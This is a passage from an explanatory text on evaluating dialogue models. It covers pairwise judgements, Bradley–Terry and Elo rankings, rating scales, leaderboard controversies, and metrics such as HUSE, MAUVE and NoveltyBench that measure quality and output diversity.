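If both judges choose each side half the time, expected chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.5, and agreement in 80% of cases gives a kappa of 0.6. If both judges say "left" 90% of the time, they will agree in 82% of cases by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 82% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0. A low kappa can result from careless judges, a vague question or two equally good replies.

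Ties can change how large a win looks. Gu and colleagues let judges answer "tie" when two replies were equally good or equally bad, and between 34% and 48% of the answers were ties, compared with at most 10% in the DialoGPT study. On informativeness, DialogBERT won 38% of its comparisons with a network called BART, lost 19% and tied 43%. Its win rate could be reported as 38%, as 60% if a tie counts as half a win, or as 67% if ties are left out.

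### From judgements to a ranking

The simplest ranking orders systems by their share of wins. This is unfair if some of them faced weaker opponents, so researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each system i a strength sᵢ, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A system with a strength of 2 should beat one with a strength of 1 two times in three. If β is the natural logarithm of the strength, the same assumption is

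ln [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = βᵢ − βⱼ

A program searches for the system strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. With those strengths, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

The DialoGPT study compared the informativeness of replies from three sources: the plain model, a version that chooses among 16 replies by p(S|T), and people on Reddit. With neutral answers left out, the chosen replies beat the plain ones 3,269 to 2,474 and the human ones 3,011 to 2,755, while the human replies beat the plain ones 3,044 to 2,722. If we set the plain model's strength to 1, the best fit to these counts gives people 1.15 and the chosen replies 1.29.

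| Comparison | Actual share of wins | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen replies against plain | 56.9% | 56.3% |
| People against plain | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Chosen replies against people | 52.2% | 52.9% |

A model that gives each system a single strength fits these results to within a percentage point. It would not fit this closely if preferences were circular. For example, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each two times in three, the model would give all three the same strength and predict even odds for every pair.

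The model can also predict the results of comparisons that judges never made, such as human replies against beam search. Judges preferred plain DialoGPT to the beam-search version by 3,230 to 2,408, which gives beam search a strength of 0.75. Human replies should therefore beat beam search on informativeness about 61% of the time (1.15 / 1.90).

### What judges take "informative" to mean

Zhang, Sun and colleagues asked judges which of two replies was "more contentful, interesting and informative". Judges could choose a reply because it was more entertaining, even if it told the reader nothing they wanted to know. The judges had no facts to check the replies against.

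In *HYBRIDIALOGUE*, Nakamura, Levy and colleagues (2022) used "informativeness" differently, to mean how accurate a reply was compared with a human answer. They trained a small DialoGPT model to answer questions about Wikipedia pages. One version received only the conversation, and another also received the passage or table entries that contained the answer. Two crowdworkers rated the informativeness of each of 200 replies from 1 to 5.

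| Model received | BLEU | Informativeness | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 14.7 | 3.13 | 3.88 | 3.98 |
| Conversation and source | 21.6 | 3.49 | 3.59 | 3.68 |

One error that Nakamura and colleagues describe is the model's claim that Spain's immigrant population increased by 700,000 in 1998, when the right year was 2005. A judge who compares this reply with the human answer should mark it down, but one who is shown two replies and no facts might well prefer it to a vaguer reply because it contains a number and a date.

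The definition of informativeness also affects whether a metric seems to agree with people. In the table, BLEU and informativeness rise together, as expected when both compare a reply with a human answer. In the DialoGPT study, beam search raised the BLEU score, but judges found its replies less informative than the plain model's. Part of this difference comes from the tasks, since a factual question has fewer right answers than a Reddit comment. But a researcher who read only that a metric "correlates with human ratings of informativeness" couldn't tell which of the two qualities the raters had judged.

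Like "informativeness", "fluency" means different things in different studies. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) describes three studies of fluency. One gave hardly any definition, another used the word to mean that a text was grammatical, and a third used it to mean that a text was both grammatical and logical. An earlier survey of 165 papers found more than 200 names for qualities and grouped them into 71 distinct ones. Belz and colleagues extended the list to 111 using two more surveys.

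Belz and colleagues decide what a study measured by looking at the name of the quality, its definition and the question that judges answered. If these disagree, they go by the question, because that is what the judges responded to. In one of their examples, researchers reported scores for "naturalness" but had asked whether a native speaker could have produced the text. Belz and colleagues classify this as native-speaker likeness. They point out that a question about an overdrawn bank account is perfectly native English, but isn't a natural thing to say in the middle of cooking instructions.

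By the same rule, the informativeness scores of Nakamura and colleagues measure accuracy. The standard list defines informativeness as a quality of the output's content alone, which can mean how densely a text is packed with information or whether it contains enough. This definition fits summaries and descriptions better than chat, where a reply's informativeness depends on the question. For example, "Twenty-five" is informative after "How old are you?" but useless after "Where do you live?"

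Belz and colleagues' list also distinguishes informativeness, where more is better, from diversity, which they class as a "feature". The better system may be more or less diverse, depending on the purpose. Asking raters which replies are more diverse therefore doesn't measure which are better.

A standard list makes studies easier to compare but can't cover every purpose. When Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria from their survey of papers into these categories, they had to add six more. Researchers can also record the details of a study on a standard form, such as *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), which has a separate set of questions for each quality.

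### DialoGPT's replies, as people and metrics scored them

The DialoGPT judges answered three questions about each pair of replies: which was more relevant to the previous turn, which was more informative, and which a person was more likely to have written. The table gives the percentage of answers for each side. PersonalityChat was an older Microsoft chatbot, and the larger model had 762 million parameters.

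| Comparison | Relevance | Informativeness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain against PersonalityChat | 72–19 | 77–19 | 76–20 |
| Plain against beam search | 50–40 | 54–40 | 54–40 |
| Plain against larger model | 45–45 | 48–47 | 47–47 |
| Plain against chosen by p(S\|T) | 40–52 | 41–54 | 41–54 |
| Plain against people | 45–47 | 45–51 | 45–50 |
| Chosen by p(S\|T) against people | 48–43 | 50–46 | 50–46 |

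The answers to the three questions are almost the same. The informativeness and human-likeness columns never differ by more than a point, although a dull reply can be very human-like. Perhaps the better systems were better in every way. But judges who answer three questions in a row about the same two replies may also form one general preference and repeat it, much as GPT-3.5 mixed up criteria when it scored summaries.

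The paper's appendix describes the differences between the plain model and people as not statistically significant, but its table of tests supports this only for relevance (p = 0.055). The human replies did significantly better on informativeness and human-likeness (p ≤ 0.0001).

The paper also computes its standard errors as if all 6,000 judgements were independent, although three judges read each pair. If those three always agreed, the chosen replies would lead the human ones on informativeness by only 1.9 standard errors, not 3.4. The evidence that DialoGPT's replies were more informative than people's is therefore weaker than the reported p of 0.0009 suggests.

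Zhang, Sun and colleagues also computed automatic scores for human replies. They treated one person's reply as a system's output and compared it with the other people's replies. They did this on their own Reddit test set and on one from DSTC-7, a 2019 competition, where each prompt had five references.

| Replies | BLEU-4, Reddit | BLEU-4, DSTC-7 | Distinct-2, Reddit | Distinct-2, DSTC-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
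| Plain | 4.6% | 2.3% | 26% | 40% |
| Beam search | 7.9% | 6.1% | 49% | 51% |
| People | 7.5% | 3.1% | 63% | 67% |

On DSTC-7, replies generated with beam search had almost twice the BLEU score of replies written by people. Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute this tentatively to a trained model's tendency to write something close to the average reply, rather than to more realistic replies. A reply close to the average has an advantage in any comparison with references. The judges preferred people's replies to the plain version's, and the plain version's to those from beam search, which is the reverse of BLEU's order.

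Distinct-2 does put people first but, like BLEU, it puts beam search above the plain version.

### Rating whole conversations

Comparing pairs of single replies is a poor way to find out what a chatbot is like to talk to. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers chatted with a chatbot for six turns and then rated the conversation. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each of the chatbot's 28 versions. Rating suits a study of this size because it requires only 28 sets of ratings, while comparing every version with every other would require 378 sets of comparisons.

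The crowdworkers answered eight questions, most on a scale from 1 to 4. For engagement, they said how much they had enjoyed talking to the other user. The other questions covered interest, repetition, listening, fluency, whether the replies made sense, how much the chatbot asked about the crowdworker, and whether it seemed to be a person.

See and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour in two ways. One was to train the network further on replies labelled for a feature, such as how specific they were or whether they contained a question, so that the researchers could then ask for more or less of it. The other needed no retraining. When the program chose each word, it added a bonus or penalty to the word's log-probability. To reduce repetition, they penalised words and word pairs that the chatbot had already used. To make replies more specific, they rewarded rare words. If R is the number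 of replies in the training data and c is the number that contain a word, the word's rarity is

IDF = log(R / c)

rescaled so that the commonest word scores 0 and the rarest 1. The weight on this bonus controls how specific the replies are. When a user said they were studying law, a weight of 0 produced "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3, the chatbot added a question about how long they had been studying. At 7, it claimed to have majored in a "spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 most of the reply was gibberish.

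The table shows the average ratings. All the versions with a weight also have the penalty for repetition.

| Version | Word rarity | Interest | Sense | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 2.35 | 3.40 | 2.35 |
| Less repetition | 0.18 | 2.96 | 3.68 | 2.89 |
| Weight −10 | 0.11 | 2.38 | 3.33 | 2.43 |
| Weight −4 | 0.15 | 2.64 | 3.56 | 2.78 |
| Weight 4 | 0.21 | 3.00 | 3.63 | 2.99 |
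| Weight 6 | 0.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 | 2.96 |
| Weight 8 | 0.40 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 2.40 |
| People | 0.21 | 3.23 | 3.84 | 3.31 |

Reducing repetition made by far the biggest difference. In the original chatbot's replies, 47% of word pairs had already occurred in its earlier turns, compared with 5% in human conversations. Judges can't notice this repetition if they see only one reply at a time.

Judges did not always find more specific replies more engaging. Engagement was highest at a weight of 4, where the words were about as rare as in human conversation, and fell to 2.40 at 8. Scores for making sense were already falling at 6. The rise in engagement from 2.89 to 2.99 could be chance, because with about 100 judges per version the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.12. The fall to 2.40 is much larger than that error.

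The bonus for rare words doesn't depend on the prompt, so it is at best a rough way to make a reply more informative. See and colleagues also tried rewarding words close in meaning to the user's last message. When they examined 100 examples, they thought a moderate setting made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, but crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener. See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers mind slightly nonsensical replies more than researchers do, and mind bland or unrelated ones less.

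How close the chatbot came to human scores also depended on what raters were asked. The most engaging version, which asked a question in about two thirds of its turns, scored 3.07 for engagement, compared with 3.31 for people. For seeming human, it scored only 2.42, compared with 3.40 for people.

### Ratings against direct comparison

See and colleagues were surprised that specificity had so little effect on the interest ratings, so they ran a pairwise test. New judges read two recorded conversations side by side and chose the more interesting speaker. Each comparison was between a version made to be more specific and the version with only the repetition penalty, which had an interest rating of 2.96. After removing unreliable judges, the researchers had about 300 choices for each comparison, with an average kappa of 0.6.

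| Version | Interest rating | Share of wins on interest |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 4 | 3.00 | 75.5% |
| Weight 6 | 3.06 | 84.1% |
| Trained to be specific | 2.90 | 56.2% |

The last version learned specificity from labelled examples instead of getting a bonus for rare words. It was rated slightly lower than the other system but won the direct comparison.

One reason is that people use scales differently. Suppose a strict judge would give chatbot A a 2 and chatbot B a 1, while a lenient judge would give A a 4 and B a 3. Both prefer A, but if the strict judge rates only A and the lenient judge rates only B, B gets the higher rating. See and colleagues used a statistical correction for differences in strictness, but they think interest is so subjective that the correction may not have been enough.

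They also suspect that the first group of judges rated the task of getting to know a stranger with an invented personality rather than the chatbot itself. The wording fits this explanation, since the rating question was about how interesting or boring the conversation had been, while the pairwise question was about the speaker. The second group also read other people's conversations, so the form of the answer was not the only difference between the two evaluations.

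Pairwise ranking is more sensitive to small differences, but it doesn't measure absolute quality, so a chatbot can win on interest even if neither speaker was interesting. It can also win on interest while making less sense than its opponent, as the version with a weight of 6 did when it won 84% of its comparisons on interest.

### Public voting

The best-known pairwise rankings now come from Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena and took its current name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Visitors choose their own prompts and decide for themselves what "better" means, so the votes measure general preference rather than any particular quality.

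The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and puts the strengths on the scale that chess players use for Elo ratings. If two models have the scores R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for each loss. The differences at the top are much smaller. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the week to 6 September 2026 lists Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4. By the formula, the first should beat the second 50.3% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, in 22nd place with 1480 points, should lose to the leader only 54% of the time. IT之家 advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

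Voters tend to prefer longer replies and ones with headings, lists and bold type. In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced a correction, called style control, that adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, and leaving out some scaling, the formula is

ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = β_A − β_B + γ (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

where L is the length of each reply and γ is the effect of length, which the program estimates from the votes. Suppose that γ is 0.6 and A's reply is twice as long as B's. The last term is then 0.2, so A should win 55% of the time even if the two models have equal strengths. Without the correction, the program would credit A with greater strength. Length turned out to matter far more than the other features. With style control, some small models with long, heavily formatted replies dropped in the ranking, among them GPT-4o mini, while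 Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The correction treats padding and substance the same way. If a model writes longer replies because it explains more, and voters like the explanation, part of that advantage is counted in γ instead of in the model's score. Style control therefore doesn't produce a ranking by informativeness.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place on the site. The version that Meta released ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

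Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on such data greatly improved a model's results on prompts like those of the site's visitors.

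Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 8 points, the highest score will be about 16 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

The site replied that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases, and that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another submits more models for testing. It also disputed some of the paper's figures. Publishing only the released model's score deals well with the problem of luck, provided that the score comes mostly from new votes, because a lucky version's score will then fall back to its true level. The complaint about data still stands, because a company that tests 27 versions also learns what voters like and can use that knowledge after the release.

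The site has since grown into a large business. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so voters may not be typical users. In September 2025 it began to sell evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within eight months this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reports that the company promised in 2025 never to favour any provider on its leaderboard. Selling analysis needn't affect the public votes, but it gives companies that can pay more information about what voters prefer.

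## Why judging one reply at a time hides a lack of variety

A voter on Arena, like a judge in most pairwise ranking studies, compares one reply from each of two systems. The voter can tell which reply is better but can't see what either system would write for the next person with the same prompt. A chatbot can therefore win nearly every comparison even if its replies vary very little.

Suppose two chatbots know the same ten jokes, and people agree on which of any two is funnier. The first chatbot picks a joke at random, while the second always tells the best one. The second wins nine comparisons in ten and ties the tenth, so it scores 95% if a tie counts as half a win. On Arena's scale, this is a lead of about 510 points, far more than the gap between the leading models there. The second chatbot gets this lead even though it tells everyone the same joke.

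Asking judges whether a reply looks human has the same problem. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, imagine a judge who knows every sentence people might write, but not which of them the model can write. If the model only produces one of those sentences, the judge can only guess whether a person wrote it, as with a perfect model. A program that copies good sentences from its training data also passes, although it can't write anything new. Adding judges doesn't help, because none of them can see which sentences the model never writes.

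### Perplexity has the opposite fault

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. If q(T|S) is the probability that the model gives to the reply T after the prompt S, and the test set has n human replies, then

perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) Σ log₂ q(tᵢ|sᵢ))

A lower score is better. Researchers usually compute it per word, but the version for whole replies is easier to follow. Suppose people answer a prompt with 100 different good replies, all equally common, and the test set contains each one once.

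| System | Good replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all 100 equally often | 100% | 100 |
| Gives one of them 99% of the time, the rest rarely | 100% | about 9,000 |
| Gives 99 of them equally often, never the last | 100% | infinite |
| Like the first, but writes nonsense 10% of the time | 90% | 111 |

A judge who reads one reply at a time can't tell the first three systems apart. Perplexity distinguishes them, but it gives the worst possible score to the third system, which is almost perfect, and hardly penalises the fourth. If replies are ten words long, the fourth system's nonsense raises the perplexity per word by only about 1%.

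Reporting perplexity alongside human ratings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that researchers often computed perplexity from the model's ordinary probabilities but had people judge replies from beam search, which looks for the most probable text. A system can then seem both varied and good when its variety was measured under one setting and its quality under another.

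### How HUSE combines the two

Hashimoto and colleagues start with a classifier that is shown a reply to a prompt and predicts whether a person or the system wrote it, when both are equally likely. The ideal score, L*, is twice the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. If the system writes exactly as people do, even the best classifier is wrong half the time, so L* is 1. If the best classifier is always right, L* is 0.

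Let h(T|S) be the probability that a person gives the reply T. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reply came from a person is h / (h + q), so the best classifier guesses "human" whenever h is larger than q. It is wrong when the less likely source wrote the reply, which gives, for each prompt,

L* = Σ min(h(T|S), q(T|S))

with the sum running over all possible replies. For the four systems in the table, L* is 1, 0.02, 0.99 and 0.90. The score is low for the system that repeats itself, and it falls only slightly when a system lacks one reply in a hundred.

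The best classifier needs only two numbers for each reply, h and q. The model supplies q. Nobody knows h, so Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 crowdworkers rate how typical each sentence was, and took the average. On sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each sentence really occurred. Their practical score, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), takes five steps:

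1. Collect 100 human replies and 100 from the system.
2. For each reply, record the average typicality rating and the logarithm of q divided by the reply's length.
3. Plot each reply as a point, with both values scaled to have the same spread.
4. For each point, find the 16 nearest others and guess that the reply came from whichever source is more common among them.
5. Double the share of wrong guesses.

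To separate quality from diversity, the researchers repeat the procedure with the human ratings alone. This gives HUSE-Q, the quality part. If the classifier makes fewer errors once it also has the model's probabilities, people must have missed something, and Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of diversity:

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

One of their examples is a news story about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that had dismissed its president and general manager. Crowdworkers gave the human headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", the same rating as the system's. But the system gave the human headline an extremely low probability, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two jobs. The classifier could therefore recognise the headline as one the system wouldn't have written. In the same way, it could catch a program that copies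 its training data, because such a program gives new human sentences little probability.

The table shows results for headlines and for Reddit chat at two temperatures. The lower temperature makes word choice more predictable.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
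| Chat | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

A developer who looked only at human ratings would lower the temperature for both tasks, because the ratings then hardly distinguish the system from people. For headlines, this would be a mistake if the aim is to write as people do, since the overall score halves. With 200 sentences, each HUSE score has a standard error of roughly 0.05 or 0.06, so that fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall for chat, from 0.56 to 0.49, could easily be due to chance. For chat, the lower temperature seems to have improved quality about as much as it reduced variety.

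HUSE can show that a system is bad but not that it is good, because a classifier with imperfect information makes more errors than the ideal one, which raises the score. It also needs many ratings (4,000 for 200 sentences) and the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release for their chatbots.

### MAUVE compares two collections of text

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) avoids human ratings. It turns thousands of human and machine texts into embeddings, sorts them into 500 clusters of similar texts, and calculates the shares of human texts (P) and machine texts (Q) that fall into each cluster. A text generator can err by writing things that people don't or by failing to write things that they do.

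The program measures both errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the second kind, this would be

KL(P|Q) = Σ P log₂ (P/Q)

which is infinite if the system misses even one cluster that people use, just as perplexity can be. MAUVE therefore compares P and Q with a mixture of the two, R. If people use two clusters equally and the system uses only the first, an even mixture has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and KL(P|R) is about 0.21 bits. Varying the proportions of the mixture produces a curve of one kind of error against the other, and the area under a rescaled version of this curve is the MAUVE score. It is 1 if the two collections have the same shares.

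Pillutla and colleagues compared eight versions of GPT-2 that differed in model size and in how they chose words. MAUVE's correlation with human rankings was 0.95 for how human-like the text was and 0.81 for how interesting it was, while the correlations for distinct-4 were 0.74 and 0.52. But the judges compared one continuation from each version, so they couldn't have noticed a lack of variety. Their agreement with MAUVE is therefore good evidence that it measures quality, but little evidence that it measures diversity. MAUVE also pools continuations of many different openings, so a model that always continued the same opening in the same way could still score well.

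### What preference training does to variety

Developers of current chatbots use single-reply judgements for training as well as for testing. A common method is to collect human choices between pairs of replies and train a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people will prefer. The chatbot then learns to maximise its expected reward,

E[r(S,T)]

where r(S,T) is the reward for the reply T. As *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) explains, this can concentrate the model on a few high-reward replies while suppressing others that are equally valid. If one joke has a reward of 8.1 and nine others have 8.0, the chatbot with the highest average tells the first joke every time.

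Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. If p₀ gives the earlier probabilities and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

p(T|S) ∝ p₀(T|S) × e^(r(S,T)/β)

Suppose two replies start with equal probability, and one has a reward 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, so it ends up with 99.3% of their combined probability. Replies with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities. The penalty therefore preserves variety among about equally good replies only if the reward model gives them nearly equal rewards.

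Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety models lose. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from preferred and rejected answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. The researchers generated 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the replies' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the diversity of the base model, before any of these three stages.

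| Version | Imitation | Preferences | Reinforcement | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before it answers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Preference training narrowed the replies, especially in Instruct, but imitation had already removed more variety in both versions. Think had learned from the answers of only two other models. Instruct started from the partly trained Think and imitated a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety before preference training removed it again. In this family of fairly small models, the examples a model imitates therefore affect variety at least as much as the preferences it learns from.

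The story results are a real case of the joke-telling problem. A language-model judge preferred stories from both finished versions to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 (the Vendi score) fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A score based on wording would not have shown this loss. EAD, the version of distinct-n corrected for length, rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think because its stories became more varied in wording even as their content became more similar.

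Some loss of variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct replies only. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On one of the programming tests, less than 10% remained, so most of the fall came from the model giving fewer wrong answers.

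*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that replies can be either less or more varied than the texts they should resemble, depending on the model and the data, and that further training on examples can correct either fault.

### Two tests of how much chatbots repeat themselves

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) looked at 67 recent papers that introduced benchmarks and found that over 90% tested only one reply per prompt. Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts, all chosen because they have many good answers. They wrote 100 of the prompts and took the other 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations, then sent each prompt ten times to each of 20 models.

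A trained classifier groups the ten replies, putting two together if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. The number of groups is the "distinct" score. A second score, utility, also counts quality. It assumes that after each reply the user asks for another with probability 0.8, and it gives no credit for a reply that repeats an earlier one. If uᵢ is the quality of the i-th reply from 1 to 10, then

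utility = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × Σ 0.8^(i−1) × uᵢ

where the sum leaves out repeats. A chatbot that gives the same perfect reply ten times scores 10 × 0.2 / 0.893, or about 2.2. One that gives ten different replies of quality 5 scores 5, although it would lose every comparison of single replies.

| Model | Distinct replies in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
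| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Llama model had the most varied replies but low utility, because many of them were poor. The small Gemma model scored higher than the larger one on both variety and utility. But larger models weren't always more repetitive, since GPT-4o scored slightly above GPT-4o mini.

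Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts. When asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o replies printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. People from one university are probably more alike than chatbot users in general, but they still gave more varied answers than the three leading models they were compared with. Telling the models to give unique answers hardly helped. Asking for a different answer while the earlier ones remained in the conversation brought all three roughly up to the human level, so the models could produce other answers but seldom did without being asked.

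The classifier is the weakest part of the benchmark. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) later found a correlation of only 0.60 between its decisions and people's, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked whether different models also give similar replies. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations, chose 100, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's replies to the same prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' replies was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote word-for-word the same motto for a page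 about success and wealth.

It is hard to say how alarming a similarity of 0.8 is. Randomly paired replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those mostly answered different prompts, and Jiang and colleagues call the figure only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using replies from 43 of the original models, they picked out pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In the original study, 61% of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same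 question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river. People may well do the same, since the comparison is ancient. Neither study has human replies to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Counting uncertainty over whole replies

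Finished chatbots often write longer replies than base models, which makes their variety harder to compare. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, therefore measured the uncertainty of whole replies. Their measure, Canopy Entropy, is the conditional entropy H(T|S), or diversity per prompt. A program generates replies and uses the model's own probabilities to add up the entropy of each choice of next token (a word or part of one), including the choice to stop. A model that writes 100 tokens with 2 bits of uncertainty each has a total of 200 bits. One that writes 300 tokens with 1 bit each has 300 bits, so it can have more possible replies even though each token is more predictable.

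They compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions in three model families, on mathematics, programming, sentence completion and stories. Uncertainty per token fell in all twelve comparisons, and total entropy fell in all but two, both on stories, which are shown below. The choices per token are effective numbers, and total entropy is in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

| Model | Choices per token, before and after | Total entropy, before and after |
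|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 → 3.1 | 1,320 → 471 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0 → 2.1 | 445 → 454 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.7 → 2.2 | 692 → 892 |

The 2% rise for Qwen is well within its margin of error, but Gemma's 29% rise is not. The fine-tuned Gemma had fewer choices at each step and wrote longer text.

More possible texts don't necessarily mean more ideas, so Cheng and colleagues also measured how much 100 replies to each prompt varied in meaning, using the average distance between their embeddings. They then fitted a statistical model to predict this distance from the uncertainty per token, controlling for length, task and model family. An increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty raised the predicted distance, on a log-odds scale, by 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for fine-tuned ones, nearly three times as much. They conclude that fine-tuned models turn uncertainty into differences of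 meaning more efficiently.

This usefully corrects the idea that fine-tuning only removes variety, since more of a base model's uncertainty seems to go into wording or digression. But a steeper slope also makes variety of meaning fall faster as uncertainty falls, and fine-tuning lowers uncertainty. At average uncertainty, the fine-tuned models already scored 0.325 lower. If a base model is half a standard deviation above the average and its fine-tuned version half a standard deviation below, the formula, leaving length aside, gives the base model 0.34 and the fine-tuned one −1.33. The result is therefore compatible with the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues measured. The study can't isolate the effect of preference training, because it compared only the beginning and end of the whole process.

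### When variety is worth having

Whether narrowing matters depends on the request. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types by what should differ between two replies. The table gives their examples for five of these types.

| Request | What should vary |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The answer, if it is correct |
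| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
| Tell me a riddle. | The creative elements |
| What is a good Mother's day gift? | The views or perspectives |

When Jain and colleagues told language-model judges what should vary for each type of request, the judges' decisions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.94. The test used only 105 pairs of replies, but it suggests that a judge can recognise useful variety if somebody first specifies what would be useful.

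Users who ask again for stories, brainstorming or gift ideas usually want something new, and if many users get the same few ideas, they may produce similar work. It is less clear whether advice should vary. As the NoveltyBench paper points out, one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably give the same answer each time, while a crowd would name many cars. A chatbot can imitate the consistent adviser or the crowd, but not both. In medicine or law, where users rely on a correct answer, consistency usually matters more than variety.

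Even when only one answer is right, variety can help a program that answers the same question several times and takes the most common answer. On school mathematics problems, the base Olmo model was right 56% of the time, and a vote among 16 attempts added 24 percentage points because its wrong answers were scattered. Think gained only 0.4 points from voting, but it was right 93% of the time without it and so was still more accurate. On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, voting made all the models worse because the most common answer was often the misconception.

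## How metric scores and human judgements are combined

A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots gives more informative replies can have people compare a few hundred replies or run a metric on many thousands. The human result is imprecise because the sample is small, and the metric's result is precise but may be wrong. The developer can also combine the two, which helps more when the metric closely follows human ratings of those replies.

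### Agreement over replies and over systems

Suppose that K systems each reply to the same J prompts. Let hᵢⱼ be the human rating of system i's reply to prompt j, and mᵢⱼ the metric's score for it. System-level correlation averages each system's scores first, then compares the K averages:

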